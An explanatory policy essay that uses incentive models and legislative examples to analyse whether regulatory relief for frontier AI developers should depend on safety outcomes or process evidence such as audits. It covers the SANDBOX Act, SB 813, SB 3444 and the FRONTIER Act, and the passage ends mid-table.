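# Regulatory relief tied to safety outcomes when developers' safety effort is hidden

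## The regulator's problem: rewarding care it cannot see

Regulatory relief is any lightening of the burden that regulation places on a firm. An agency may inspect a plant less often, waive a rule, let a bank hold less capital, or shield a company from lawsuits. Governments grant relief for many reasons, including to reward firms that look safe. In the late 1990s, for example, the US Federal Highway Administration ran a pilot project with more flexible rules for "exemplary" motor carriers. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a report on a workshop of regulators and scholars, mentions the project among several American experiments of the period.

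A regulator offering this kind of reward needs a way to test safety. Under outcome-tied relief, it grants or withdraws relief based on results, such as recorded incidents, injuries or losses. It can instead use process evidence, meaning audits, inspections, documents and conversations with staff that show how the firm goes about its safety work. Lawmakers now face this choice over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some AI bills and laws offer them lighter regulation in return for some evidence of safety.

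The choice is hard because the regulator cannot see most of what it wants to reward. People inside a developer decide how long to test a model before release, how hard to try to break its safeguards, how many engineers to put on security, and whether an odd test result justifies a delay. Economists call this hidden effort. It costs the firm money, but other people bear part of the loss if something goes wrong, so the firm has a reason to do less of it than the public would like, an incentive known as moral hazard. Incidents give the regulator only a noisy signal of how careful a firm has been, because they also depend on luck, and so careful firms sometimes have accidents while careless ones often avoid them.

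### Hidden effort, hidden type, and the cost of relief

Besides the effort a firm chooses to make, a regulator may be unable to see traits that the firm cannot change, or cannot change soon. Economists call this a hidden type. For instance, a developer may know that its way of training models tends to produce systems that leak private data, while the regulator does not. In this case, tying relief to outcomes directs it somewhat more often to safer developers, without making any developer more careful. Suppose half of all developers have a 0.5 chance of an incident in each period, the other half have a 0.2 chance, and none of them can change their odds. If the regulator gives relief to every developer that has no incident in a period, about 62 percent of the recipients will be from the safer half. If the chances were 0.02 and 0.01 instead, the safer share would be only 50.3 percent.

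Real firms have both hidden types and hidden effort. Hiriart and Thomas (2015), in *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly*, study a price-regulated monopoly that could cause a large accident. The hidden type in their model is how efficiently the firm can produce, not how risky it is. The regulator sees the firm's production cost but cannot tell whether a low cost reflects natural efficiency or hard work, and it cannot see what the firm spends on prevention. They find that the regulator can always encourage both cost-cutting and safety, though sometimes it must leave the firm more profit to do so. This is only partly reassuring for AI regulation, because their regulator pays the firm and can adjust the payment freely, whereas an AI regulator can mostly just impose or lift burdens.

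Regulatory relief also differs from a cash bonus, which costs the public only money. Waiving an inspection may cost the treasury nothing, but the public loses whatever protection the inspection provided. If it provided none, the regulator should probably drop the inspection for everyone. An agency that inspects a firm less often also learns less about it, including whether it still deserves the relief. Finally, relief can never be worth more to a firm than the burden of the rules it lifts, and this limit matters a great deal when the accident in question is rare.

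### How large the reward must be

A one-period model shows the main difficulty. A developer chooses between taking care and cutting corners. Taking care costs the developer c and lowers the chance of an incident during the period from q1 to q0. The regulator cannot see the choice, but it sees whether an incident occurs, and it grants relief worth R to the developer only if none does. The developer is risk neutral, meaning it considers only its average gain, and the worst the regulator can do is withhold the relief.

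A careful developer gets the relief with probability 1 − q0 and pays for its care, so it expects (1 − q0)R − c. A careless one expects (1 − q1)R. Taking care is at least as good as cutting corners when

R ≥ c / (q1 − q0).

The reward must be at least the cost of care divided by the amount by which care reduces the chance of an incident, so it has to be larger when care makes less difference. Hiriart and Thomas find a condition of the same form for a fine after an accident. The fine must be at least the extra cost of prevention divided by the reduction in the chance of an accident.

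Unconditional relief gives the developer no incentive to take care. If the developer receives R whatever happens, it expects R − c with care and R without, so it saves c by cutting corners, however large R is. Such relief may still have other merits, such as reducing paperwork or speeding up research.

Suppose care costs a developer 3, and incidents such as data leaks or harmful answers that get past a filter are frequent, with a chance of 0.5 for a careless developer and 0.2 for a careful one. Care is then worthwhile for the developer if the relief is worth at least 3 / (0.5 − 0.2) = 10. Now suppose the regulator is worried about a rare disaster, with a chance of 0.02 for a careless developer and 0.01 for a careful one. Care still halves the risk, but the relief must now be worth at least 3 / (0.02 − 0.01) = 300, a hundred times the cost of care. The relief also barely distinguishes careless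 developers from careful ones, because a careless developer avoids disaster and collects it in 98 periods out of 100.

When disasters are rare, a clean record is very weak evidence of care, so relief granted for one does little to single out careful developers. The probability of getting through a period without a disaster is 0.98 for a careless developer and 0.99 for a careful one. A disaster is stronger evidence. It is twice as likely if the developer is careless, so seeing one should double the regulator's odds that the developer was careless. Where incidents are frequent, a single incident multiplies those odds by 2.5, which makes it about as informative as a rare disaster.

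### Adding an audit

Suppose the regulator can also send in an auditor, who passes a careful developer with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.4. The regulator could grant relief to any developer that passes, or only to one that passes and also has no incident. For each rule, the table gives the smallest relief that makes care worthwhile and the average amount a careful developer then receives. The calculations treat the auditor's mistakes as independent of the luck that produces incidents, and they leave out the cost of the audit.

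| Relief depends on | Careful developer qualifies | Careless developer qualifies | Relief needed | Expected relief to a careful developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent incidents | 0.80 | 0.50 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Audit | 0.90 | 0.40 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Audit and frequent incidents | 0.72 | 0.20 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Rare disasters | 0.99 | 0.98 | 300 | 297 |
| Audit and rare disasters | 0.891 | 0.392 | 6.01 | 5.36 |

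The last column matters most because each unit of relief reduces the public's protection. Where incidents are frequent, considering them alongside the audit cuts the expected relief by nearly a quarter, from 5.4 to 4.2. Where the only outcome is a rare disaster, considering it as well reduces the expected relief by less than one percent, from 5.4 to 5.36.

One ratio, L, explains all five rows. It is the chance that a careless developer qualifies for relief divided by the chance that a careful one does. The expected relief to a careful developer is c / (1 − L). L is 0.625 for frequent incidents and 0.44 for the audit, and when the regulator requires both, the two ratios multiply to about 0.28. L is 0.99 for the rare disaster, so adding that test to any other barely changes the combined ratio.

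Whether an audit is better than an outcome record depends on how often careless developers pass the audit and on which outcomes the record tracks. If careless developers passed with probability 0.8, the expected relief on the audit alone would be 27, far worse than the 8.0 for a record of frequent incidents. With these numbers, the audit beats that record only if careless developers pass with probability below about 0.56. But even an audit that careless developers pass with probability 0.89, compared with 0.9 for careful ones, does slightly better than a record of rare disasters.

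Requiring both tests also makes the careful developer lose its relief more often, in 28 periods out of 100 instead of 10. This doesn't matter to a risk-neutral firm as long as the average relief is right, but it may matter to a small firm that needs the relief to stay in business.

Another reason to keep outcomes in the test, wherever they are frequent enough to be useful, is that a real developer can spend money on looking careful, a third option that the model leaves out. Suppose that for a cost of 1 it could produce documents and rehearse interviews that raise its chance of passing the audit from 0.4 to 0.9 without affecting safety. If passing earns relief of 6, that increase is worth 3, so the developer would buy the paperwork and skip the care. Incidents would still occur at the careless rate, so a regulator that also counts them has some defense. The strength of that defense depends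 on whether firms report their incidents honestly, a problem that workplace safety regulators know well.

If each unit of relief gives up one unit of protection, the same numbers show roughly when a scheme is better for the public than offering no relief and getting no care. In the frequent case, care prevents 0.3 incidents per period, so relief tied to incidents is worthwhile if an incident does harm of about 27 or more. With rare disasters, the harm has to reach 29,700 if relief depends on the disaster record, but only 540 if it depends on the audit. Disasters may do harm on that scale, which is why people worry about them, but a regulator who relied on the disaster record would still give up about fifty times more protection than necessary for the same care.

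### The informativeness principle

The general form of this reasoning comes from Holmström (1979), *Moral hazard and observability*, which considers a principal who hires an agent and sees the result of the agent's work but not the effort behind it. Paying for results makes the agent work harder, but it also exposes the agent to luck, and a risk-averse agent (one that dislikes uncertainty) has to be paid extra to accept that. The best contract is therefore a compromise between encouraging effort and limiting the agent's risk. In an example about a machine repairman, the repairman makes half the effort under the best available contract that the principal would ask for if it could watch.

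Holmström then asks when the principal should use some additional signal, such as a supervisor's report. His answer is that a signal is valuable if and only if it is informative, and he defines "informative" exactly. Write x for the result, y for the signal and a for the effort. The signal is uninformative when the probability of seeing x and y together splits into two factors,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a),

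so that effort enters only through the result. Anyone who knows x then learns nothing more about effort from y. In every other case y carries some news about effort, and a contract that uses it can leave both parties strictly better off, however noisy it is. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb put the principle in terms of likelihood ratios, that is, how much more probable an observation is under one level of effort than under another. They report that economists regard it as the most robust result in the whole literature on moral hazard.

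The principle assumes that the agent is risk averse, that payments have an upper and a lower limit, that the agent has a single best level of effort between the extremes, and that the signal costs nothing to obtain or to write into the contract. Holmström adds that if the principal can only use simple contracts of some fixed form, an informative signal may fail to improve them. A regulator that can only grant or refuse a waiver is plausibly in that position. The developer in the table is risk neutral and chooses between only two levels of care, so the principle does not strictly cover it, although the results depend on the same kind of ratio.

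More importantly, the principle doesn't indicate how much a signal is worth. Holmström points this out himself and notes that the value may occasionally be negligible. The record of rare disasters, for example, is informative by his definition, and adding it to the audit reduces the expected relief by 0.04, but collecting, verifying and arguing over the record would surely cost more than that. So although outcomes nearly always carry information about care, that alone settles very little about whether relief should depend on them.

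Holmström also describes ways to economize on signals. One is to investigate only after a bad result, which saves money when investigations are expensive. In the repairman example, the principal finds out which part of the machine failed and can go easier on the repairman if that part was outside his control. This closely resembles accident investigation, but it hardly helps with rare disasters, because investigations would almost never take place. If a developer in the example lost its relief only when a disaster occurred and it then failed the audit, the relief would still have to be worth about 273. Holmström also suggests checking at random. Auditing in one period out of five, and giving relief to every developer that does not fail an audit, lowers the required relief to 30.

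### What a developer can lose

So far the regulator has only offered a reward, but threatening a fine might seem easier. The developer's choice depends on the gap between its positions after a clean period and after a disaster, and a fine of 300 creates the same gap as relief of 300. The fine is also far cheaper. A careful developer has a disaster in one period out of a hundred, so it expects to pay only 3 in fines, compared with the 297 it would expect to collect in relief.

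If firms could pay any fine, the regulator's problem would mostly disappear. Harris and Raviv (1979) show that a principal gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, because a contract that makes the agent bear the full consequences already gives it the right incentive. In Hiriart and Thomas's model, the regulator can likewise get the ideal level of prevention without leaving the monopoly any profit, as long as the monopoly can end up with a loss. The audit in the table has value only because the regulator cannot make the developer take a loss.

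Limited liability caps what a firm can lose, whether the cap comes from the firm's assets or from the law. When Hiriart and Thomas add such a cap, their regulator can no longer create the necessary gap in payoffs by punishing the firm after an accident. It has to pay the firm more when nothing goes wrong, and the firm keeps the surplus. In the example, that surplus is the expected relief minus the cost of care, which comes to 2.4 with the audit and 294 with the disaster record.

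*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models how the cap affects care. An injurer chooses how much care to take, and more care lowers the probability of an accident that does a fixed amount of harm. The efficient level of care minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm, and an injurer that had to pay for all of the harm would choose it. But an injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a judgment of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because it can lose no more than it has. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays for any accident it causes, it takes no care if its assets are low enough, and more care as its assets grow. Shavell also describes an electric utility with assets of $100 million and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may build a plant that it should never have built.

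Later work qualified the result, though too little care remains the usual expectation. Money that a firm spends on precaution is money that its victims can no longer claim, which can make precaution artificially cheap for the firm and lead it to take too much. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* finds that this may happen in models where care makes accidents less likely, but not in those where care only makes them smaller.

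Shavell also finds that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where the injurer pays only if it failed to take proper care. Taking proper care then removes the liability instead of just making it less likely, so even an injurer with modest assets has a good reason to do so. A negligence rule corresponds to relief that depends on process evidence as well as outcomes. It shares the weakness of process evidence, since a court must be able to establish how much care the firm took.

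Withdrawing relief is a bounded punishment in this sense. Suppose full regulation costs a developer 20 per period, so relief is worth at most 20. If care costs 3, the threat of losing relief can motivate it only if care lowers the chance of an incident by at least 0.15. The frequent incidents in the example meet this threshold, and so does the audit, but care lowers the chance of the rare disaster by only a fifteenth of the required amount. The figures change somewhat when a firm could lose several years of relief at once, as with repeated inspections of polluting plants or the long accident-free records of nuclear power stations, but the punishment is still bounded.

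Liability protection is especially hard to tie to outcomes. A legislature might want to reward safe developers with a safe harbor, a rule that shields a firm from liability as long as it meets stated conditions. But a developer needs that protection only when an incident occurs, so the protection is worthless if the incident itself removes it. A safe harbor therefore has to depend on process evidence or on the developer's record before the incident.

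None of the remedies Shavell considers is complete. Compulsory liability insurance works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are and set premiums to match. If they cannot, it can make things worse, because a utility with $200 million of its own at stake may lose interest in extra inspections once a $1 billion policy covers the damage. Requiring a minimum level of assets, which Shavell (2005) revisits, keeps out firms that could cause more harm than they can pay for, but it also keeps out some that would have been willing to pay for the expected harm. Criminal penalties are costly to impose. Direct safety regulation obliges the firm to take precautions whatever its assets, but its effectiveness depends on how well the regulator knows which precautions to require.

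Limited liability is one of the main reasons for regulating safety directly. Waiving that regulation for a developer whose possible harm far exceeds its assets means relying again on the incentives that were too weak to begin with. That may be reasonable if the waived rules had little effect, or if the regulator has good evidence that the developer takes care anyway, which a few years without a disaster would not provide.

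### Regulating by outcomes or by process

The best argument for regulating by outcomes is that it lets each firm use its own knowledge to look for the cheapest way to achieve the required result. Coglianese and Nash note that outcome rules can also cope with new technology and new hazards better than rules that prescribe a design. Both advantages should matter a lot in AI, where developers usually know more about their systems than officials do and methods change within months. Participants in a workshop that Coglianese and Nash describe thought outcome rules work well where a regulator can measure the outcome directly, as with a continuous monitor on a smokestack. For rare catastrophes, the regulator has to rely on predictions from models instead, and one participant worried that firms would interpret their own models too favorably.

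Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has since become the best-known skeptic of the general enthusiasm for regulating by outcomes. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), he argues that the case for this approach is still mostly theoretical, and that it can fail badly where a regulator cannot define, measure or monitor performance. His short summary in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), gives examples. Volkswagen evaded American emissions limits for seven years. Medicine bottles that passed a child-resistance test were so hard to open that frustrated adults left them open, which put children at more risk. Early air bags passed a test with dummies the size of an average man but endangered smaller people. In each case, firms met, or appeared to meet, a target that was narrower than its purpose, and relief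 tied to a list of reportable incidents would invite the same problem. Coglianese accepts that regulators may sometimes use outcomes, but argues that they should compare the alternatives with the same care.

For AI, Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, prefer to regulate firms' processes, because the outputs a regulator would worry about are often too numerous, too hard to define, or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. They would require each firm to identify the risks of its own systems, write a plan for managing them, keep the plan up to date, and open it to auditors. They cite some evidence from other fields that this approach can work, including less toxic air pollution in American states that required firms to plan for prevention, and less foodborne illness after food producers had to adopt hazard plans. They also say that good results are never guaranteed.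 Evidence on pollution and food may not apply to frontier developers.

Coglianese and Crum still write that a firm's past performance should affect how strictly it is regulated, though their example only covers stricter oversight. If a training set or model design has leaked sensitive information before, the regulator might demand more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or its own approval of the firm's safety plan. The rarity of disasters supports treating good and bad records differently. One disaster doubles the odds that a developer was careless, which is a fair reason for closer oversight. A clean period lowers those odds by only about one percent, so it hardly justifies relaxing oversight.

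## AI bills and laws that offer lighter regulation, and what they ask in return

In 2025 and 2026, American legislators and scholars proposed several schemes that would reduce AI developers' regulation or liability if they met certain conditions. The schemes differ in the relief they offer, what a developer must do to get it, and whether a bad outcome takes it away. Hardly any would make relief depend on a developer's own safety record. Most would grant it to developers that file an application, obtain a certificate or publish a document. California's SB 813, the only American bill discussed below that has become law, was enacted without the relief it had originally offered.

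| Measure | Relief | What earns it | Does a bad outcome end it? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act (US Senate) | Waiver of federal agency rules, for up to ten years | An application and a written agreement | Not unless the firm has broken the agreement | Not passed |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | No fines under the Act | Keeping to an agreed plan and official guidance | Possibly, if testing exposes a serious risk that nobody can reduce | Law |
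| SB 813, March 2025 version (California) | A defense against injury and damage suits | A certificate from a private body | Not directly, but the certifier may lose its designation | Replaced by later versions |
| SB 813 as signed | None, though an audit counts as evidence in court | Not applicable | Not applicable | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | No liability for catastrophes | A published safety protocol and transparency report | Only if the developer was reckless or meant to cause it | Stalled since May 2026 |
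| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Freedom from some state AI laws | Nothing specific to the firm | No | In committee, under revision |

### Waivers on application

A regulatory sandbox is a program in which firms try out new products under relaxed rules. Britain started one for financial technology in 2016, and more than fifty countries have since set up similar programs for financial services, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs that committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), which would create a federal sandbox for AI.

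*S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), a bill in AGORA's database of AI legislation, would let a company apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver of particular federal rules. The company would list the rules, the foreseeable risks of waiving them, and the steps it intends to take to reduce those risks. The office would send the application to every agency whose rules are involved. Each agency would have 90 days to decide whether the benefits outweigh the dangers to health and safety, the economic damage, and the risk of unfair or deceptive trade practices, and could ask for 30 more. If an agency still sent no decision, the office would presume that the agency had no objection. An agency without the staff to study an application in that time would therefore let the waiver go ahead without checking the company's claims.

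A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for ten years in all. In return, the company would sign an agreement to take certain precautions. It would also have to report any incident that harms a consumer's health and safety, causes economic damage or involves an unfair or deceptive trade practice. It would have to do so within 72 hours of the incident.

The incident reports have little effect on the waiver. Under the official congressional text, the office "shall" grant a renewal unless relevant circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement and failed to correct the problem. The office may revoke a waiver early only for a breach of the agreement, and only after giving the company at least 30 days to fix it. An incident is not a breach, so a company could have one every month, report each on time, take every promised precaution,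 and still have a strong claim to renewal.

Incidents can still matter indirectly. A serious one might count as a material change, although the company would then have to submit a new or amended application, not leave the program permanently. An incident might also lead the office to check whether the company had broken a promise, since companies must hand over their records on request. This would resemble Holmström's suggestion of investigating only after a bad result, but the bill doesn't require an investigation.

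Leaving incidents out of the test has some merit. A company risks its waiver by hiding an incident and keeps it by reporting one, so it has a fairly good reason to be honest. If any incident ended the waiver, the company would have a reason to hide incidents. It may still prefer to stay quiet under the bill, because consumers would keep their existing right to sue for damages. That right also means that a company could have to pay for a bad outcome, even though the bill would suspend enforcement by agencies.

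Safety outcomes would affect the rules more than the companies. Each year the office would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend because companies had been "able to operate safely" without them, and Congress could consider the list under a fast-track procedure. This is a poor test of rules meant to prevent rare accidents. Suppose a rule cuts a company's chance of causing a disaster over two years, the length of a waiver, from 2 percent to 1 percent. If ten companies operate without the rule for that long, there is still an 82 percent chance that none of them has a disaster, and the office could then recommend repealing a rule that halves the risk.

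The program's stated purposes are new products, economic opportunities, jobs and innovation, so Cruz doesn't present the relief as a reward for safety. He argues that inflexible federal rules hold American developers back in a race with China, and that the agencies' review would deal with the risks. The US Chamber of Commerce, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Abundance Institute, a think tank, support the bill. The National Consumer Law Center joined a letter against it and, on its page about the letter, objects to waivers of federal law that could last a decade. The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) takes a position in between, favoring sandboxes but recommending that American lawmakers learn from how other countries have designed theirs.

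The bill has not advanced so far. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025), lists no action after its introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, so Cruz's party will then be in the minority.

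The European Union's AI Act offers narrower relief in its own sandboxes. A company in a sandbox must still comply with the Act, but under Article 57 the authority cannot fine it for an infringement if it keeps to its agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The company remains liable for damage to third parties. The authority can suspend the testing or end the company's participation if it finds a significant risk that no one can effectively reduce. A company that had kept all its promises could therefore lose its relief because of a bad test result, which the SANDBOX Act would not allow before a waiver expired. The European authority would still have to judge the remaining risk, and could not decide from a count of past incidents alone.

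### Protection for certified developers

Other proposals offer protection from lawsuits. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, set out an influential one in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Governments would license private bodies to certify frontier developers that volunteer, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This is a version of a regulatory market, in which private regulators compete for firms under government supervision.

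State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a similar scheme in California's SB 813. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an affirmative defense, so a developer could have defeated a suit for personal injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified when the injury happened. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, so a person injured by a certified model through the developer's carelessness would have had no claim.

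Certification itself would have depended on evidence of the developer's safety process. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its members, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certifiers would audit developers to verify that they had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices before and after releasing a model. A certifier would have to withdraw the certificate of a model that no longer met the requirements. An accident would have no automatic consequences for the developer, but the attorney general could revoke the certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm.

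This moved the outcome test from the developer to the certifier. That helps when accidents are rare, because a certifier's record covers many developers. Suppose a certifier has twenty clients, each with a 1 percent chance of a disaster per period if the certifier is strict and a 2 percent chance if it is lax. If disasters are independent, the chance of at least one in a period is 18 percent for a strict certifier and 33 percent for a lax one. That difference is much more useful than the one between 1 and 2 percent. But few companies train the most capable models, and with only five clients the chances fall to about 5 and 10 percent. A certifier also can't lose more than its business, which might be worth very little compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

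The committee's staff criticized the bill, arguing that immunity discourages careful planning and leaves victims to bear losses for which they are not responsible. They also pointed out that each certifier would audit its own independence from the industry, and that the attorney general could not modify a certifier's plan. Fathom, the organization sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier and estimated that only a handful of bodies would qualify. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually disagree about liability, both opposed the bill. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed it as a voluntary process that would reward cooperation and early action instead of relying on litigation. A backer quoted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office at the bill's launch thought it would give developers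 "a strong competitive advantage". The committee approved the bill by ten votes to none.

The protection then shrank in stages. A later version of the bill replaced the affirmative defense with what BillTrack50 (2025) describes as a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume a certified developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. Another Senate committee held that version back on 23 May 2025. In January 2026 McNerney returned with an amended bill. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), a new state commission would oversee what the bill now called independent verification organizations. By the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, the commission had also been dropped, and an existing state agency would designate the organizations instead.

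The signed text, copied in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has one sentence about lawsuits over harm from AI. Under it, a developer's audit to one of the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The text contains no defense or presumption. A developer can tell a jury about its audit, and the jury can decide how much that matters. This comes close to the negligence rule that Shavell favors for firms with limited assets. How much it will encourage care depends on how good the audits are. Even a lenient audit would be relevant, although the injured person's lawyers could point out how lenient it was.

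The law expressly allows companies to develop and operate AI without an audit, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating auditors. Under those criteria, an auditor may charge the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result.

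The outcome test for certifiers disappeared along with the liability shield. When deciding whether to suspend or terminate a designation, the agency must consider failures to follow standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's integrity or competence. The list does not include harm from a model the auditor assessed, although the agency might treat a serious case as a sign of incompetence. This omission is easier to defend now than it would have been in 2025, when a certificate could defeat an injured person's claim. A certifier that approved a dangerous model then directly harmed the public, so the state had more reason to hold it responsible for the result.

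### Immunity for published safety plans

The Illinois bill SB 3444 would have required less of developers than SB 813 and protected them in more serious cases. It would have relieved frontier developers of liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026).

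Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would have qualified if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website. It could also have met the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety and security rules or by making an agreement with a government agency.

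A published protocol is weak evidence of hidden effort, since almost any large company, even a careless one, can write a protocol. Publication might do more good if outsiders could check whether the company followed its protocol, or if a false statement carried a heavy penalty.

The form of the relief makes matters worse, because immunity is worth more to a careless developer than to a careful one. Suppose the rare disaster in the model, which has a chance of 0.02 for a careless developer and 0.01 for a careful one, would cost either of them 300 in damages. Immunity then saves the careless developer an average of 6 per period and the careful one 3. Without immunity, taking care costs 3 and reduces expected damages by 3, so the developer breaks even. Immunity removes that saving but not the cost of care. A waiver that a company loses after an accident is at least worth more to a company that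 has fewer accidents.

The exception for recklessness would have preserved part of the incentive. A developer that knew of a grave danger and ignored it could still have faced a lawsuit. But a developer that was negligent, for example by doing too little testing to find the danger, would have been shielded from one. The bill might therefore have discouraged developers from searching thoroughly for dangers, since a developer that never found one would be hard to call reckless.

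OpenAI announced its support for the bill in April 2026. Until then it had mostly opposed bills that would have made developers liable. Several policy experts told Wired that this bill went further than those OpenAI had backed before (quoted in Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) called the bill's standard very low and thought it was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, under which developers would publish a safety and child protection plan, report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people, and be liable for certain harms to children.

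SB 3444 never reached a vote in the full Senate. On 22 May 2026 it went back to the Assignments Committee, where Illinois bills usually go when they miss a deadline. The legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act the same month, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The act requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and to have independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Illinois, like California, passed a law requiring process evidence in the same year that a liability shield failed there.

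### Federal duties in place of state ones

Companies that operate across the United States must follow the AI laws of many states, but a federal law could preempt (override) some of these. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, while still letting them regulate how people use the models.

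In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would take on federal duties. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists the main ones. Each developer would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, disclose its risk assessments before releasing a new model, and hire a licensed auditor every six months to check whether it was following its plan. Auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per day for each violation. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk.

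These duties are stricter in some respects than the state laws they would replace. For instance, they require two audits a year, while Illinois requires one. Developers would mainly gain a single set of rules and protection from future state laws.

Preemption is a poor way to reward individual companies because it restrains states and so benefits every developer at once. A developer that neglected its safety plan might pay heavy fines, but it would get the same relief from state law as its most careful competitor. Because this relief is unconditional, all the incentive to take care would have to come from the audits and fines. Under the draft, preemption and the new duties would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so a bad accident might persuade Congress to let states regulate again. But developers would all keep or lose preemption together, regardless of which one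 caused or prevented an accident.

The draft met hostility from labor unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission on AI, and its sponsors then split it up. Over the summer, the House Science Committee passed eleven bills containing most of the package. The safety duties went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November and thought a full House vote was possible in December.

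The FRONTIER Act applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Section 9(b) originally barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still have enforced general laws, protected minors, regulated companies that deploy AI and set conditions for their own purchases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

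*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, called the bill's rules the strongest yet proposed at the federal level, but predicted that neither safety advocates nor technology companies would be entirely happy with it. Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville researcher who has long warned about AI risk, told the newspaper that the bill was a "positive step". Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, wants Congress to pass it.

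On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would turn the preemption clause into a floor, overriding only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. This would remove most of the relief, because the state laws that burden developers most are likely to be the more protective ones. Companies would have to meet the federal duties and many of the state duties too. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

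The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, still wants a single national standard. Its chief economist estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for privacy and civil liberties, has opposed the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws without a statute. A floor should suit such critics better, though someone would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Both questions will pass to a Congress with Democratic majorities, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may act sooner.

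### A choice of tracks

Roland Fryer, an economist at Harvard, argues in a March 2026 essay for the Wall Street Journal that present AI laws burden all companies alike and that regulators learn very little from them about which companies are dangerous. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, he adds that he works with companies that have abandoned hiring algorithms he considers fairer than human judgment because the legal risk was not worth it.

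He proposes letting each company choose between two tracks, according to *WSJ Opinion*, a reader's summary of the essay. On Track A, the company faces lighter compliance rules but gives a certified auditor complete access. On Track B, it keeps its secrets but faces strict liability, with penalties equal to the actual cost of any harm to society. A safe company has little to fear from an auditor, so it should choose Track A, while a risky company should prefer Track B. The regulator would learn from these choices which companies are safe.

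A numerical example shows how this could work. Suppose a safe firm has a 0.2 chance of an incident in each period, a risky firm has a 0.5 chance, and an incident does harm of 40. On Track B, each firm pays for the harm it does. On Track A, it pays nothing for incidents, but it spends 2 on compliance and faces a penalty of 40 if it fails the audit. The auditor fails safe firms with probability 0.1 and risky ones with probability 0.6. These are the average costs:

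| | Track A: open to an auditor | Track B: pays for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe firm | 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 6 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 |
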